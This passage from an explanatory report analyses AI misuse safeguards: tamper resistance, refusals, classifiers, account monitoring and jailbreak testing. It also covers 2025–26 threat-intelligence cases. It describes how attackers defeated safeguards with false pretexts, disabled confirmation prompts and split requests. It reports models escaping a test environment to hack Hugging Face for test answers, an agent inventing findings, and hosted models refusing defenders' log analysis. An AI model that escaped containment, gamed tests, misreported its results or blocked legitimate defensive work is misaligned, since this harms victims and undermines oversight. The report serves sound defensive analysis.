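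The cost of an attack also has a ceiling. Tamirisa and colleagues assume that no attacker will spend a large fraction of what the model cost to train, because they could then train their own without safeguards. The filtered models were originally trained on about 1,800 times as many tokens as the attack used, so training a copy from scratch at the same rates would cost around $145,000. That is the most any safeguard in a model of that size can make an attacker spend on computing. If computing became 30 per cent cheaper every year, the ceiling would fall to about $50,000 in three years.

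One reply is that data costs more than computing. The WMDP questions and documents cost more than $200,000 to make, and O'Brien and colleagues estimate that good material for an attack could require tens of thousands of dollars and a lot of expert time. Dangerous material should be harder to collect than their harmless substitutes. Casper and colleagues are less sure that the need for data would slow an attacker down. An attacker might have an unfiltered model write the material, although an attacker with a capable unfiltered model would have little need for the filtered one.

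A second hope is that the assistants will refuse to help. O'Brien reports that the safeguards on Claude Fable, one of Anthropic's closed models, have begun to flag some of his work on making training more efficient. But he has had no trouble using agents to start and supervise training runs, which is the part an attacker needs. An attacker could also use an open-weight agent.

Model size could also affect how well protection lasts. Larger models cost more to train, which raises the upper limit on the cost of undoing a filter, but nobody has shown whether the number of training steps needed to undo one rises or falls with size. Casper and colleagues note that larger models learn more from each example, so they may need stricter filters. O'Brien would like to see this studied.

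Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, argue that it is far too early to dismiss tamper resistance and that developers should invest more in it. Because they don't expect it to work alone, they would combine it with protection outside the model, such as stricter screening of synthetic DNA orders, and with release standards that get tougher as models become more capable. On this view, a safeguard that costs only a few thousand dollars to remove is still worth having if the delay is used to work on those other measures.

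### What each defence costs to beat

The table compares the cost of the cheapest known attacks with RAND's budgets of $1,000 for a lone amateur (OC1), $10,000 for a capable specialist (OC2) and $1 million for a criminal group (OC3). The computing costs are for a model with 7 or 8 billion parameters and, for fine-tuning, cover 40 attempts to find settings that work, as in TamperBench.

| Defence | How an attacker gets past it | Rough cost | Whom the cost deters |
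|---|---|---|---|
| TAR | 500 steps of fine-tuning | $4 an attempt, $160 for 40 | Nobody with some technical skill |
| SEAM | Editing out the refusal signal | Minutes to hours on one processor | Nobody |
| TAR with ART | Editing, then rewording the requests it still refuses | Little more than for SEAM, plus some patience | At most casual users |
| Filtered biology, facts supplied at run time | Finding the right documents | Almost nothing for someone who knows the field | Casual users who don't know what to look for |
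| Filtered biology, knowledge put back by training | More than 10,000 steps, plus suitable data | Over $80 an attempt and $3,200 for 40, plus perhaps tens of thousands of dollars for data | Casual users and lone specialists |

Data filtering is the only design whose measured cost to undo exceeds what a lone specialist can spend, and only if he has to pay for the data. A criminal group could afford it, though few groups could expect to make money from pathogens. A state has its own biologists and would be unlikely to depend on a small open model for this knowledge. None of the costs in the table would deter a criminal group or a state from attacking a model's refusals.

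A casual user's skill and budget hardly matter for getting past refusals, because he can download a model from which somebody else has removed them. TAR or ART would therefore have to defeat the most persistent hobbyist. Very few hobbyists would have reason to spend tens of thousands of dollars teaching a model about pathogens. A filter may thus protect against casual users for longer than the cost of undoing it suggests, since somebody would have to pay that cost before anyone else could download a restored copy.

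All of this assumes that adversaries want the protected model specifically, but they have many unprotected ones to choose from. In October 2025, Casper and colleagues reviewed the documentation for that year's most downloaded open model families, one from each of ten developers. Six developers mentioned some effort to make the training data safer, though not always by filtering it before the main training. Only OpenAI, for gpt-oss, reported testing the effects of tampering with the weights. None mentioned training a model to resist tampering.

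## What still protects a model that stays on its provider's servers?

Someone who discards the vendor's harness but keeps calling a closed model such as GPT or Claude can't tamper with its weights. Every request is still subject to the model's trained refusals and any other safeguards the provider runs around it.

These safeguards now hold back substantial hacking ability. On 1 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported on tests in Zero Energy, a simulated company network that it had hardened with outside help. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), AISI switched off the safeguards on three OpenAI models and told them to take control of the research department's Windows systems. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours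 and cost $168, which even RAND's lone amateur could afford. A real break-in would probably be harder, because the network was small, no security team responded to alarms, and a router misconfiguration gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended.

### Refusals, classifiers and probes

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes how the company protects its July 2026 flagship, Sol, and two cheaper models, Terra and Luna. OpenAI trains them to help with security education, debugging and a person's own search for flaws in code. They should refuse to develop malware for indiscriminate use or to chain exploits against other people's live systems.

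On test prompts about severe biological misuse, Sol responded safely 94.3 per cent of the time with no other safeguards running, slightly less often than GPT-5.5 (95.8 per cent). But Sol refused only about 1 per cent of harmless biology requests, compared with 8 per cent for GPT-5.5. Making a model more useful to biologists may weaken its refusals a little, which would leave more harmful requests for the other safeguards to stop.

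Classifiers check the conversation in two stages. A fast classifier checks whether a message concerns biology, chemistry or cyber security. If it does, a slower model that OpenAI trained to reason about its rules identifies what kind of threat, if any, the response poses and blocks it if the risk is too high. On deliberately difficult examples, the two stages together caught 94.8 per cent of the biology cases they should have caught, but only 80.6 per cent of the cyber security cases.

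OpenAI trains the refusals separately from the classifiers so that they are less likely to fail on the same requests. If the failures were independent, a dangerous biology request would get past both about 3 times in 1,000 (0.057 × 0.052 ≈ 0.003). The real figure could be much higher, because the two rates come from different sets of examples and an attacker can look for wording that gets past both.

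Cyber security is harder to police because criminals and professional testers ask for the same things. Anthropic's post on the safeguards for its Claude Fable 5 model divides requests into four categories, from prohibited uses such as ransomware to benign ones such as fixing known flaws. Penetration testing falls in between because its legitimacy depends on who is doing it and whether they have permission, which a classifier can't check by reading the request. Anthropic therefore aims to block penetration testing and exploit development on Fable 5 until it has better ways to identify legitimate users. As a precaution, it also blocks many harmless requests that look similar, and this "safety margin" is wider for Fable 5 than for its other models.

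Sol and Terra also have activation classifiers, which are probes that read the numbers inside the model as it writes. If these suggest that harmful content is coming, the system stops sending text to the user while a separate check examines the answer, then blocks the answer or lets it continue. A probe may detect harmful content before the model writes it, even if the request looked innocent, but it can't detect a harmful purpose that nothing available to the model indicates. OpenAI has to train new probes for each model because the internal patterns differ.

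### What the provider knows about the customer

OpenAI also looks for patterns across conversations that no single message would reveal. An account that crosses a set threshold may go to deeper automated review and sometimes to a human reviewer. OpenAI can then watch the account more closely, block more of its requests, restrict its access to the riskiest capabilities or ban it. Companies that build products on OpenAI's models can attach an identifier to each of their users, which lets OpenAI act against one abusive user without cutting off the company.

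This monitoring depends on what the provider can see. OpenAI says in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) that it may have less insight into users who reach its models through another company's platform. It also counts zero data retention, an arrangement some customers have, among its "no-visibility uses".

A provider may know little about who holds an ordinary account. In June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public, the US government barred non-citizens from using it or Claude Mythos, a related model for trusted organisations. The government had reportedly learned that Amazon had found a jailbreak in Fable's cyber safeguards. According to Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*, Anthropic couldn't tell citizens from other users, so it suspended access for everyone until the government lifted the restrictions.

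Providers can ask for more information from people who want more capability. In February 2026 OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber, which gives security professionals fewer refusals after they verify their identity. By April it was expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Individual members must also use stronger account security, and OpenAI lists hardware security keys among the things they should check if they lose access. Such a key is a small device the user needs to log in, so a thief with only the password can't take over a verified account.

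The table gives the three levels that OpenAI offered with GPT-5.5. The company now calls its tiers Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red.

| Level | Safeguards | Intended work |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Standard | Secure coding, code review and patching |
| GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access | Fewer unnecessary blocks for verified defenders | Malware analysis and checking reported flaws |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | A specialised model with stronger verification and account controls | Authorised penetration testing and exploit development |

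Approved members still get some refusals, and they may not resell their access or build it into products for their own customers. They may test only systems they own or have permission to test. OpenAI runs a similar programme for biology, but it accepts only vetted organisations.

### An attack in harmless-looking pieces

The man with the grudge might never ask the model to break in. He could ask how a certain kind of mail server handles logins, then for help with a script that copies messages, then why the script failed, all of which system administrators ask every day.

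| Safeguard | What it can see | What it misses when someone splits an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Trained refusal | The conversation so far | A purpose that the conversation never reveals |
| Request classifier | The messages and the model's replies | Steps that are acceptable one at a time |
| Activation probe | The model's internal activity as it writes | A harmful use that the model doesn't suspect |
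| Account monitoring | Patterns across an account's conversations | Steps that the attacker takes outside that account |
| Identity check | Who holds the account | What that person intends |
| Tiered access | Who has applied, and for what work | Misuse by an approved member |

Long attacks normally give the provider many chances to detect them. If an attack had five recognisably harmful steps and the classifiers caught each with a probability of 80.6 per cent, all five would get through about once in 3,600 attempts (0.194^5 ≈ 0.0003). This assumes that the classifiers' mistakes are independent and, more importantly, that every step looks harmful. The 80.6 per cent figure does not measure how often the classifiers catch steps that look like ordinary administration.

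An attacker who splits up an attack also has to know which steps to ask for, and that knowledge is much of what an unskilled person wants from an agent. An agent that works alone keeps sending its goal and findings back to the provider, so the provider can see far more of an autonomous attack than of one that a skilled person directs piece by piece. Open-weight models can help with the planning, though, so this protection will probably shrink as they improve.

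Instead of splitting the attack, someone could look for a universal jailbreak, which works on many kinds of request without rewriting. OpenAI used more than 700,000 processor-hours on automated searches for these, then tested the best one on CyberGym, where the agent had to get past the safeguards across hundreds of tool calls. With blocking switched off, the jailbroken Sol solved 83.0 per cent of the tasks, against 83.6 per cent without the jailbreak, so the jailbreak hardly affected its ability. With blocking on, it solved 10.0 per cent. After OpenAI adjusted the safeguards, it solved none, though this shows only that OpenAI could block an attack it already knew about.

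Adversaries also get around server-side safeguards with false pretexts, many accounts, resold access and stolen keys. A stolen key makes the attacker's requests look like a legitimate customer's, and one criminal used such a key for about three weeks, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026).

### How long official testers have needed

AISI measures the strength of safeguards by how long its experts take to get past them. It reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) that it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by the head of its red team, which attacks models to test them, compares different kinds of misuse on one model. Later figures come from The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) and from OpenAI's system card.

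| Test | Kind of misuse | Expert time |
|---|---|---|
| First of two leading models, 2024–25 | Biological | 10 minutes |
| Second model, released six months later | Biological | Over 7 hours |
| One model, undated talk | Biological | About 5 hours |
| The same model | Other harmful requests | About 10 minutes |
| OpenAI's newest ChatGPT, reported in May 2026 | Hacking | About 6 hours |
| GPT-5.6, July 2026 | Hacking | Often "within hours" |

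The first two rows are the best evidence that safeguards improved, because AISI tested both models for the same kind of misuse. The testers used a publicly known jailbreak on the earlier model but had to develop their own for the later one. AISI attributes the improvement to extra layers of protection, such as real-time monitoring, and to faster repair of known jailbreaks. The hacking figures suggest that some providers have since strengthened their cyber safeguards too, though the tests differ too much to show a reliable trend.

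Real attackers would probably need longer than the official testers to develop an attack. When AISI tested GPT-5.6, the testers could read the monitoring model's reasoning and the exact policy wording, and could immediately see how the classifiers had labelled each attempt. A real attacker has none of this access and risks losing their account. AISI expects that a novice would take far longer than its experts to develop a similar attack. But a criminal group can spend months on the problem and hire an expert.

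A jailbreak also doesn't last as long as a model stripped of its safeguards, because a provider can block it for all its users at once. OpenAI worked to fix the jailbreaks that AISI had reported by the launch of GPT-5.6. AISI expected more testing to find similar jailbreaks, so the provider's advantage is that attackers have to keep finding new ones.

The hours also don't measure how much harm a jailbreak allows. Anthropic has drafted a severity scale based on how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of task it works on, and how easily someone could find it and turn it into a working attack. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model find the flaw before then would have been severe, but it would score zero now because every scanner detects Log4Shell.

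Safeguards vary widely between providers. AISI found almost no relation between a model's general ability and its resistance to attack (R² = 0.097, or about a tenth of the variation). Resistance depended mostly on how much effort the company had put into defending the model. FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, compared four leading models in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) and found that the most expensive to jailbreak reliably cost more than 100 times as much as the cheapest. An adversary whose task all four models can do can choose the one with the weakest safeguards. Strong safeguards at one company therefore mainly prevent misuse of abilities that its rivals' models lack.

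### The misuse that Anthropic didn't find

Anthropic's September 2026 report covers operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Suspected state-sponsored groups, criminals and politically motivated individuals were among those who used the Haiku, Sonnet and Opus versions of Claude in these operations. Only one case involved Fable or Mythos-class models, which have Anthropic's heaviest safeguards. It was a case of illicit distillation, in which someone trains another model on Claude's answers. Anthropic says these safeguards greatly reduce the models' ability to carry out harmful cyber tasks.

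The safeguards may well have kept attackers away. Sophisticated groups continually test Anthropic's protections, according to the report, so they had probably tried the stronger models. The ARTEX operator switched to Chinese models when Opus 5.5's guardrails hindered him, so refusals can drive an attacker to another product.

But there are other explanations. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, so the public could use it for at most about a third of the period, and the June suspension shortened that further. Mythos was available only to trusted organisations. Both models probably cost more to use than Anthropic's others. Many criminals may also have had no need for them, since Opus was good enough for attackers to steal data from many companies.

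A small sample could also produce this result by chance. Suppose Anthropic had caught 30 operations and the newest models had handled one request in twenty. If attackers used the newest models as often as everyone else did, there would be a 21 per cent chance that none of the 30 operations involved them (0.95^30 ≈ 0.21). These numbers are invented because Anthropic didn't publish the figures needed for a real calculation.

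The report also omits any misuse that Anthropic failed to detect. An attacker skilled enough to get past Fable's classifiers might also be harder to detect, so undetected misuse could be more common on the best-protected models. Anthropic published its most notable cases, not a typical sample, and it has a commercial interest in its safeguards looking effective. The absence of known cases is modest evidence that the safeguards work, and it would be stronger if the models had been widely available for a year.

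### When safeguards block the defenders

In July 2026 Hugging Face discovered that AI agents had broken into part of its systems. To find out what the agents had done, its responders needed to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, and they first turned to leading hosted models. Hugging Face says in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands and exploit code. The responders then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on their own machines, and finished in hours instead of the usual days. This also kept the attack data, and the credentials mentioned in it, inside the company.

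*OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, a newsletter article, identifies the hosted models as Claude Opus and Fable, though Hugging Face didn't name them. If the article is right, the Fable blocks were mistakes by Anthropic's standards. In its post about Fable, Anthropic lists log analysis and incident response as benign uses that its classifiers should not block, though it admits that the safety margin produces some false alarms.

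The attackers were OpenAI's own models. OpenAI (2026) said it had been testing the hacking ability of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, with reduced refusals and without the classifiers it uses for customers. The models escaped from the test environment and broke into Hugging Face to find the answers to the test. Server-side safeguards did not prevent the attack because OpenAI had switched them off.

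Critics concluded that guardrails had hindered defenders rather than attackers. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, quotes David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, who said there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle easily. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, whose business depends on open models, said that defenders need the same capabilities as attackers, who ignore guardrails, and can't have tools that refuse to examine malicious code during an attack. In *When Guardrails Go Wrong* (2026), Andrew Ng, a computer scientist and AI educator, accepted that models should refuse clearly criminal requests, but argued that whether people use a model responsibly matters more than whether its makers try to make it safe.

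The critics are right about log analysis, because refusing to explain a past attack does little to hinder attackers and delays the victim. Their argument is weaker for other hacking tasks. Sacks assumes that Chinese models can already do whatever American ones refuse to do. That was true of reading these logs but may not be true of breaking into a hardened network. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on Zero Energy even with its safeguards off, so a guardrail on the newer Astra models may withhold something that attackers can't easily get elsewhere. Hugging Face itself said its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

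Providers can reduce the harm that safeguards cause defenders without removing the safeguards for everyone. OpenAI added Hugging Face to Trusted Access for Cyber after the attack and encouraged other defenders to apply. It acknowledges that the new safeguards on Sol, which block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those on earlier models, cause trouble for legitimate users. In ChatGPT and Codex, these users can retry a blocked request on a less capable model.

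Vetted access helps most if a company arranges it before an attack. OpenAI doesn't approve applications automatically, and a small company may not think to apply until someone has broken in. Members also have to send their data to OpenAI, and approval doesn't include zero data retention by default. Hugging Face therefore advises defenders to choose and test a capable model they can run on their own machines before they need it. That option depends on open models staying available, and Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* reported that the Trump administration was considering a ban on them.

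## What did the threat-intelligence reports of 2025 show?

AISI's testers have a provider's permission to attack its safeguards and risk nothing if they fail. Most public evidence about adversaries without permission comes from threat-intelligence reports, in which a provider or security company describes misuse it has detected. These reports usually cover who the users probably were, what they asked the model to do and how the company responded, mostly by closing their accounts.

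During 2025, criminals and spies began using agents to carry out break-ins instead of only asking a chatbot for advice. In January, Google reported that state-sponsored groups from more than 20 countries had used its Gemini chatbot during 2024 for security research, coding and online influence, but had found no new techniques, according to TechTarget. By November, Anthropic had described an espionage campaign in which an agent did most of the work.

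### Extortion, ransomware and malware

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes the best-known criminal case of the year. In about a month, a criminal whom Anthropic labels GTG-2002 used Claude Code to steal data from possibly 17 or more organisations, including healthcare providers, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions. Most ransomware gangs lock a victim's files, but this criminal threatened to publish the stolen data instead. The ransom notes demanded between $75,000 and $500,000 in Bitcoin. Anthropic doesn't say whether anyone paid.

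Claude scanned thousands of remote-access systems for weak ones, collected passwords, decided which data to take, read the victims' financial records to set a ransom, and wrote the ransom notes. None of the safeguards prevented this. The criminal had switched off Claude Code's confirmation prompts and written a cover story about authorised security testing into the standing instructions that the agent reads in every session. Anthropic detected the activity, apparently through its analysts' investigation rather than an automatic alarm. It banned the accounts, began work on a classifier for this kind of attack, and passed technical details to partners. These steps may help later targets, but they came too late to protect the 17 victims in this case.

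In August, Anthropic stressed that one person with an agent could do the work of a whole criminal team. In *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), a November report on a newer case, it stressed that people had still directed the earlier extortion, which started from remote-access connections they had already compromised. Both descriptions can be true, but Anthropic's emphasis evidently depends on the point it is making.

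The August report also covers GTG-5004, a seller in the UK who had offered ransomware on criminal forums since at least January for $400 to $1,200. Anthropic judged that the seller couldn't write the encryption or fix faults without Claude's help. It banned the account and developed new ways to detect people who upload, modify or generate malware. But Anthropic inferred the seller's lack of skill from the conversations, and someone who asks an assistant to do everything may just be saving time. It also reported no sales or victims. If the product worked, even a buyer with $1,000, the lowest attacker budget RAND considers, could have bought the $800 kit without encountering Anthropic's safeguards.

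Detection may also come too late to keep malware out of circulation. Anthropic found a Russian-speaking developer through Clio, a tool that analyses conversations while protecting users' privacy. Samples of his malware had appeared on VirusTotal, a public service for scanning suspicious files, within two hours of Claude writing the code. The samples came from Russia, the UK and Ukraine, which suggests he was already using the malware, although malware authors sometimes upload their own files to check whether antivirus programs detect them.

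OpenAI caught another Russian-speaking developer sooner. According to its June 2025 report, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, he signed up with temporary email addresses, used each ChatGPT account for one conversation about one small improvement to his code, and then abandoned it. Looking for patterns only within each account would probably have missed him. OpenAI's wider monitoring found the accounts, though the company doesn't explain how. He also revealed his working control server by pasting error messages into ChatGPT. OpenAI banned the accounts and worked with the code-sharing site to take down his malware, which he had disguised as a video game tool. OpenAI saw no sign that the malware had spread widely.

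In an October update with the same title, OpenAI described a Russian-speaking operator who directly asked ChatGPT for exploits and for a keylogger, a program that records what someone types. ChatGPT refused, so he asked for harmless-looking pieces of code instead and probably assembled them elsewhere. The refusals delayed him, but he could get around them because he knew which pieces he needed. Many of his requests required deep knowledge of Windows. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had given him abilities he couldn't have got from public sources.

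### North Korean job fraud

North Korean operatives also take remote jobs at foreign technology companies under false identities, and their salaries help pay for the country's weapons programmes. The FBI estimates that this brings in hundreds of millions of dollars a year. The regime used to train these workers for years, but the operatives Anthropic caught seemed unable to write basic code or a professional email without Claude. They still passed interviews and kept their jobs. About 80 per cent of their use of Claude looked like the daily work of someone already employed.

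Refusals are of little use here, because a request to repair a web page is the same whether or not the person asking has lied to his employer. Anthropic found the accounts by following up public reports and information from partners, then banned them. OpenAI described similar schemes in June. The organisers automated résumé writing and looked for people in the US who would receive company laptops that others could then control from abroad. OpenAI couldn't establish the users' nationality, but it noted that they had exposed the whole operation by using ChatGPT at every step. It shared what it learned with other companies and the authorities.

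Anthropic stopped one North Korean group before it started using Claude. The group sends software developers fake job offers that contain malware. In October 2024 it created four Claude accounts, using internet addresses that security researchers had already linked to North Korea. Anthropic's automated systems banned two of the accounts at once, and the group abandoned the other two without sending a message. But the wider campaign continued without Claude, and outside researchers later counted more than 140 victims. This screening also depends on the adversary having a known record, and few first-time offenders have one.

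### State groups with everyday requests

Most of the state-linked groups in the 2025 reports used chatbots for routine writing and coding. OpenAI banned Chinese-language accounts that drafted phishing emails and whose activity resembled that of a known group that targeted Taiwan's semiconductor industry and American academics. The users also wanted help with their malware, and OpenAI judged them competent but unsophisticated. Another group worked in Korean on malware and fake login pages, and used each account for one kind of task. Many of these requests could have come from an ordinary programmer.

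Chinese groups in the June report had similar habits, but one of them was researching how to use ChatGPT and DeepSeek to automate break-ins. Some of the accounts also asked for help running models such as DeepSeek on their own machines, where OpenAI would not see what they did.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025), published in November, reports that a false pretext could get past Gemini's refusals. A China-linked actor asked Gemini to look for weaknesses in a system the actor had already broken into, and Gemini declined. The actor then claimed to be taking part in a hacking competition, got useful answers, and used the same story for many later requests. An Iranian group claimed to be students or writers of academic papers, but it also gave Gemini a script containing the address of its control server and an encryption key. Google used that mistake to disrupt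 the group's wider campaign, and disabled the accounts in both cases.

Some malware queried AI models by itself. Google saw APT28, a Russian government-backed group, use a program against Ukraine that prompted an open-weight Qwen model to write commands for collecting documents. The program reached the model through Hugging Face's hosted service, probably with stolen access keys. Nothing in Google's description suggests that the model refused. The requests were for ordinary file-handling commands and did not go through Gemini. Another malicious program searched infected computers for passwords using AI tools that the victims had installed, so any provider monitoring that traffic would have seen a legitimate customer's account.

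Google's evidence was less dramatic than its claim that adversaries had entered a new phase, in which they no longer used AI just for productivity. Of the five malware families it listed, it classed two as experimental, and one of those two couldn't yet compromise a device. Google also repeatedly described state groups as using Gemini for productivity rather than to gain new capabilities. Google Threat Intelligence Group's follow-up, *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), again reported productivity gains for the last three months of 2025.

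In a more serious case reported by Anthropic, a Chinese actor used Claude during a nine-month campaign against Vietnam and appears to have compromised large telecommunications companies, government databases and agricultural systems. Claude wrote tools, analysed findings and helped plan the next moves. Anthropic's analysts found the actor by searching for suspicious activity, so any automatic safeguards then running had not stopped the campaign.

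### Who did what in GTG-1002

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a group it calls GTG-1002, which it has high confidence was sponsored by the Chinese state. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that the group had broken into a handful of them.

The group built a framework around Claude Code. A person entered a target, and the framework broke the attack into small technical jobs, gave them to separate copies of Claude and kept track of the operation. Most of the hacking tools were ordinary open-source programs, which the group connected to Claude through the Model Context Protocol, a public standard for giving models tools. The operators claimed to work for a security company doing defensive tests.

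GTG-1002's framework gave the model jobs that each looked legitimate in isolation, without including the overall goal, so Anthropic could see less than it would of an agent working alone. Because the framework divided the work automatically, the operators didn't have to feed the model harmless-looking pieces by hand, as someone with a chatbot would. But designing such a framework takes considerably more skill than writing a cover story.

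In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude spent one to four hours finding a flaw, preparing an attack and exploring the system afterwards, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. In another, Claude took two to six hours to extract and sort a database, and a person took five to twenty minutes to decide what to keep. People therefore accounted for 1 to 14 per cent of the working time in these examples. Anthropic estimates that the agent did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work across the campaign, but doesn't say how long people spent building the framework.

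According to Anthropic's shorter summary, people made perhaps four to six critical decisions in each campaign, such as whether to move from reconnaissance to attack. The framework thus had its own approval prompts, which protected the attackers from their agent's mistakes. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented data, claiming to have passwords that didn't work and presenting public information as secret. Checking these claims may have slowed the group down more than Claude's refusals did.

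Anthropic says it eventually detected the attack because the activity was sustained. It infers that the agent was working largely on its own from the pace, which reached thousands of requests at the peak, often several per second. Anthropic then spent ten days investigating, banning accounts as it identified them and notifying affected organisations. Closing a Claude account does not remove an intruder from a victim's network, and the group also appears to have passed its access to some networks to other teams. Most of the 30 targets seem to have escaped, but their own defences may be the reason.

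The table shows how the safeguards fared in the main cases.

| Adversary | Safeguard in the way | What the adversary did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-2002, extortion | Confirmation prompts, refusals, monitoring | Switched off the prompts and invented a contract | Detected after about 17 victims |
| Malware developer, OpenAI's June report | Account monitoring | Opened a new account for each conversation | Detected early |
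| Malware developer, OpenAI's October report | Refusals | Asked for separate pieces of code | Delayed, then detected |
| North Korean job applicants | Account monitoring | Used false identities | Detected after they had found jobs |
| North Korean group with fake job offers | Account screening | Abandoned its accounts | Prevented from using Claude, but the campaign continued |
| China-linked user of Gemini | Refusals | Claimed to be in a hacking competition | Briefly delayed, then detected |
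| GTG-1002, espionage | Refusals, monitoring | Built a framework and posed as a security company | Detected after a handful of intrusions |

In the 2025 threat-intelligence reports, safeguards prevented misuse only when they acted before the adversary had sent a message. Once a conversation had started, adversaries repeatedly got past refusals by giving a false pretext.

### A year of banned accounts

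A handful of cases can't show how misuse is changing overall. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) examined 832 accounts that their company, Anthropic, banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. They chose accounts with enough detail to classify using ATT&CK, MITRE's public catalogue of attackers' techniques, which has 14 categories ranging from scouting to causing damage.

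They gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100 by adding up ratings for the actor's threat profile, the model's contribution to the harm, and the actual or possible impact. Security analysts more often multiply such factors, but multiplying would give a score of zero to someone who had built working malware and had no known victim. A high score therefore means that an account was worrying, but it doesn't mean that its attacks were likely to succeed.

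Four in five of the accounts had misused Claude Code. The share of accounts at medium risk or higher rose from 33 per cent in the first six months to 56 per cent in the second. Requests shifted from preparing attacks towards working inside networks. Help developing attack tools fell by 12 per cent between the two periods, while help listing the user accounts on a system rose by about 9 per cent. Only 54 accounts used Claude to move from one computer to another within a victim's network, but their average score was 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole sample.

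Guru and colleagues found only a weak link between technical skill and risk. After removing the skill rating from the risk score, to avoid comparing it with itself, they got a correlation of r = 0.28, which means skill accounted for roughly 8 per cent of the variation in the rest of the score. The number of techniques an account used was an equally poor guide to risk. GTG-1002 scored the maximum of 100 with 30 techniques, while several low-risk accounts used more. They attribute GTG-1002's score to the framework that linked its techniques together.

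If skill matters so little, skill-based classes of adversary, such as RAND's, are less useful for predicting who will do harm with an agent. But the sample includes only people whom Anthropic caught. Unskilled people who do little harm rarely attract attention, and the most skilled and dangerous people may avoid detection. Leaving out both groups would make the link between skill and risk look weaker in the sample, even if it were strong among attackers in general.

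Selection could also explain part of the 80 per cent figure. An agent's session gives an analyst a long series of commands to classify and a short chat gives very little, so Claude Code users were probably more likely to qualify for the study. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the rise in risk. If Anthropic got better at recognising serious misuse, the share of high scores would rise even if attackers had changed nothing. The shift towards work inside networks suggests that attackers' behaviour changed too, though better detection might also explain part of that shift.

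### Doubts about the espionage report

When security companies report on an attack, they often publish indicators of compromise, which are traces such as the addresses of the attackers' servers that other organisations can look for in their own records. Anthropic's November report on GTG-1002 had none. The University of Melbourne's *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* says defenders therefore couldn't work out whether the group had attacked them too, and contrasts the report with a detailed government advisory on other Chinese hacking.

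Many security professionals were unimpressed by Anthropic's paper. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* quotes a consultant who complained that Anthropic had shown off its AI without giving defenders a single indicator. The researcher Kevin Beaumont pointed out that the attackers' techniques were all off-the-shelf and that existing defences could detect them. Anthropic's Jacob Klein told CyberScoop that the company had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others that had information-sharing agreements with it. BleepingComputer asked Anthropic for technical information and got no answer.

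Beaumont's point about the tools is correct, and Anthropic had made it too. Anthropic's claim was about how much of the work the agent had done, which doesn't depend on new tools. *Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks* reports that independent researchers doubted that claim as well, because they thought agents couldn't yet carry out multi-step tasks without human input. Their objection looks weaker now, since a year later GPT-6 Astra took over AISI's simulated network in every completed run. That doesn't prove that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work in September 2025, and outsiders still can't check the figure.

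Anthropic's one correction came the day after it published its summary, when it changed the attack's speed from "thousands of requests per second" to thousands of requests, often several per second. By September 2026 it was including indicators of compromise in its threat reports. It also wrote that GTG-1002's methods had spread to every class of actor it investigated, partly because public attack frameworks offer much of the same tooling. Anthropic's later cases make the 2025 account more plausible but don't confirm its details.

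Other cases from 2025 have better support. OpenAI linked Chinese-language ChatGPT accounts to phishing campaigns that the security companies Proofpoint and Volexity had described separately. In at least one case, someone reportedly used the same email address to register a ChatGPT account and send phishing messages. Ukraine's national cyber-response team also reported on the APT28 malware. Proofpoint, Volexity and the Ukrainian team saw the attacks from the victims' side, so the evidence doesn't rest only on the word of the company whose model the attackers used.

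### What a provider can't see

Providers see little beyond what people do with the providers' own models. OpenAI couldn't verify what the malware developers did with their code after leaving ChatGPT, or watch the groups that were setting up DeepSeek for themselves. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) points out that adversaries also use several models in one operation. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) makes a similar point about the 832 accounts and adds that the most capable attackers may choose open models to avoid monitoring. If so, the sample probably understates what those attackers do.

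A ban may just move an adversary to another provider. In 2024 OpenAI shut down accounts that were running a covert propaganda operation, and in 2025 Anthropic found an operation linked to the same actor that was using Claude. OpenAI discovered the link only because Anthropic had published details. Another propaganda network, run by a marketing company in the Philippines, apparently tried several times to return to ChatGPT after OpenAI banned it.

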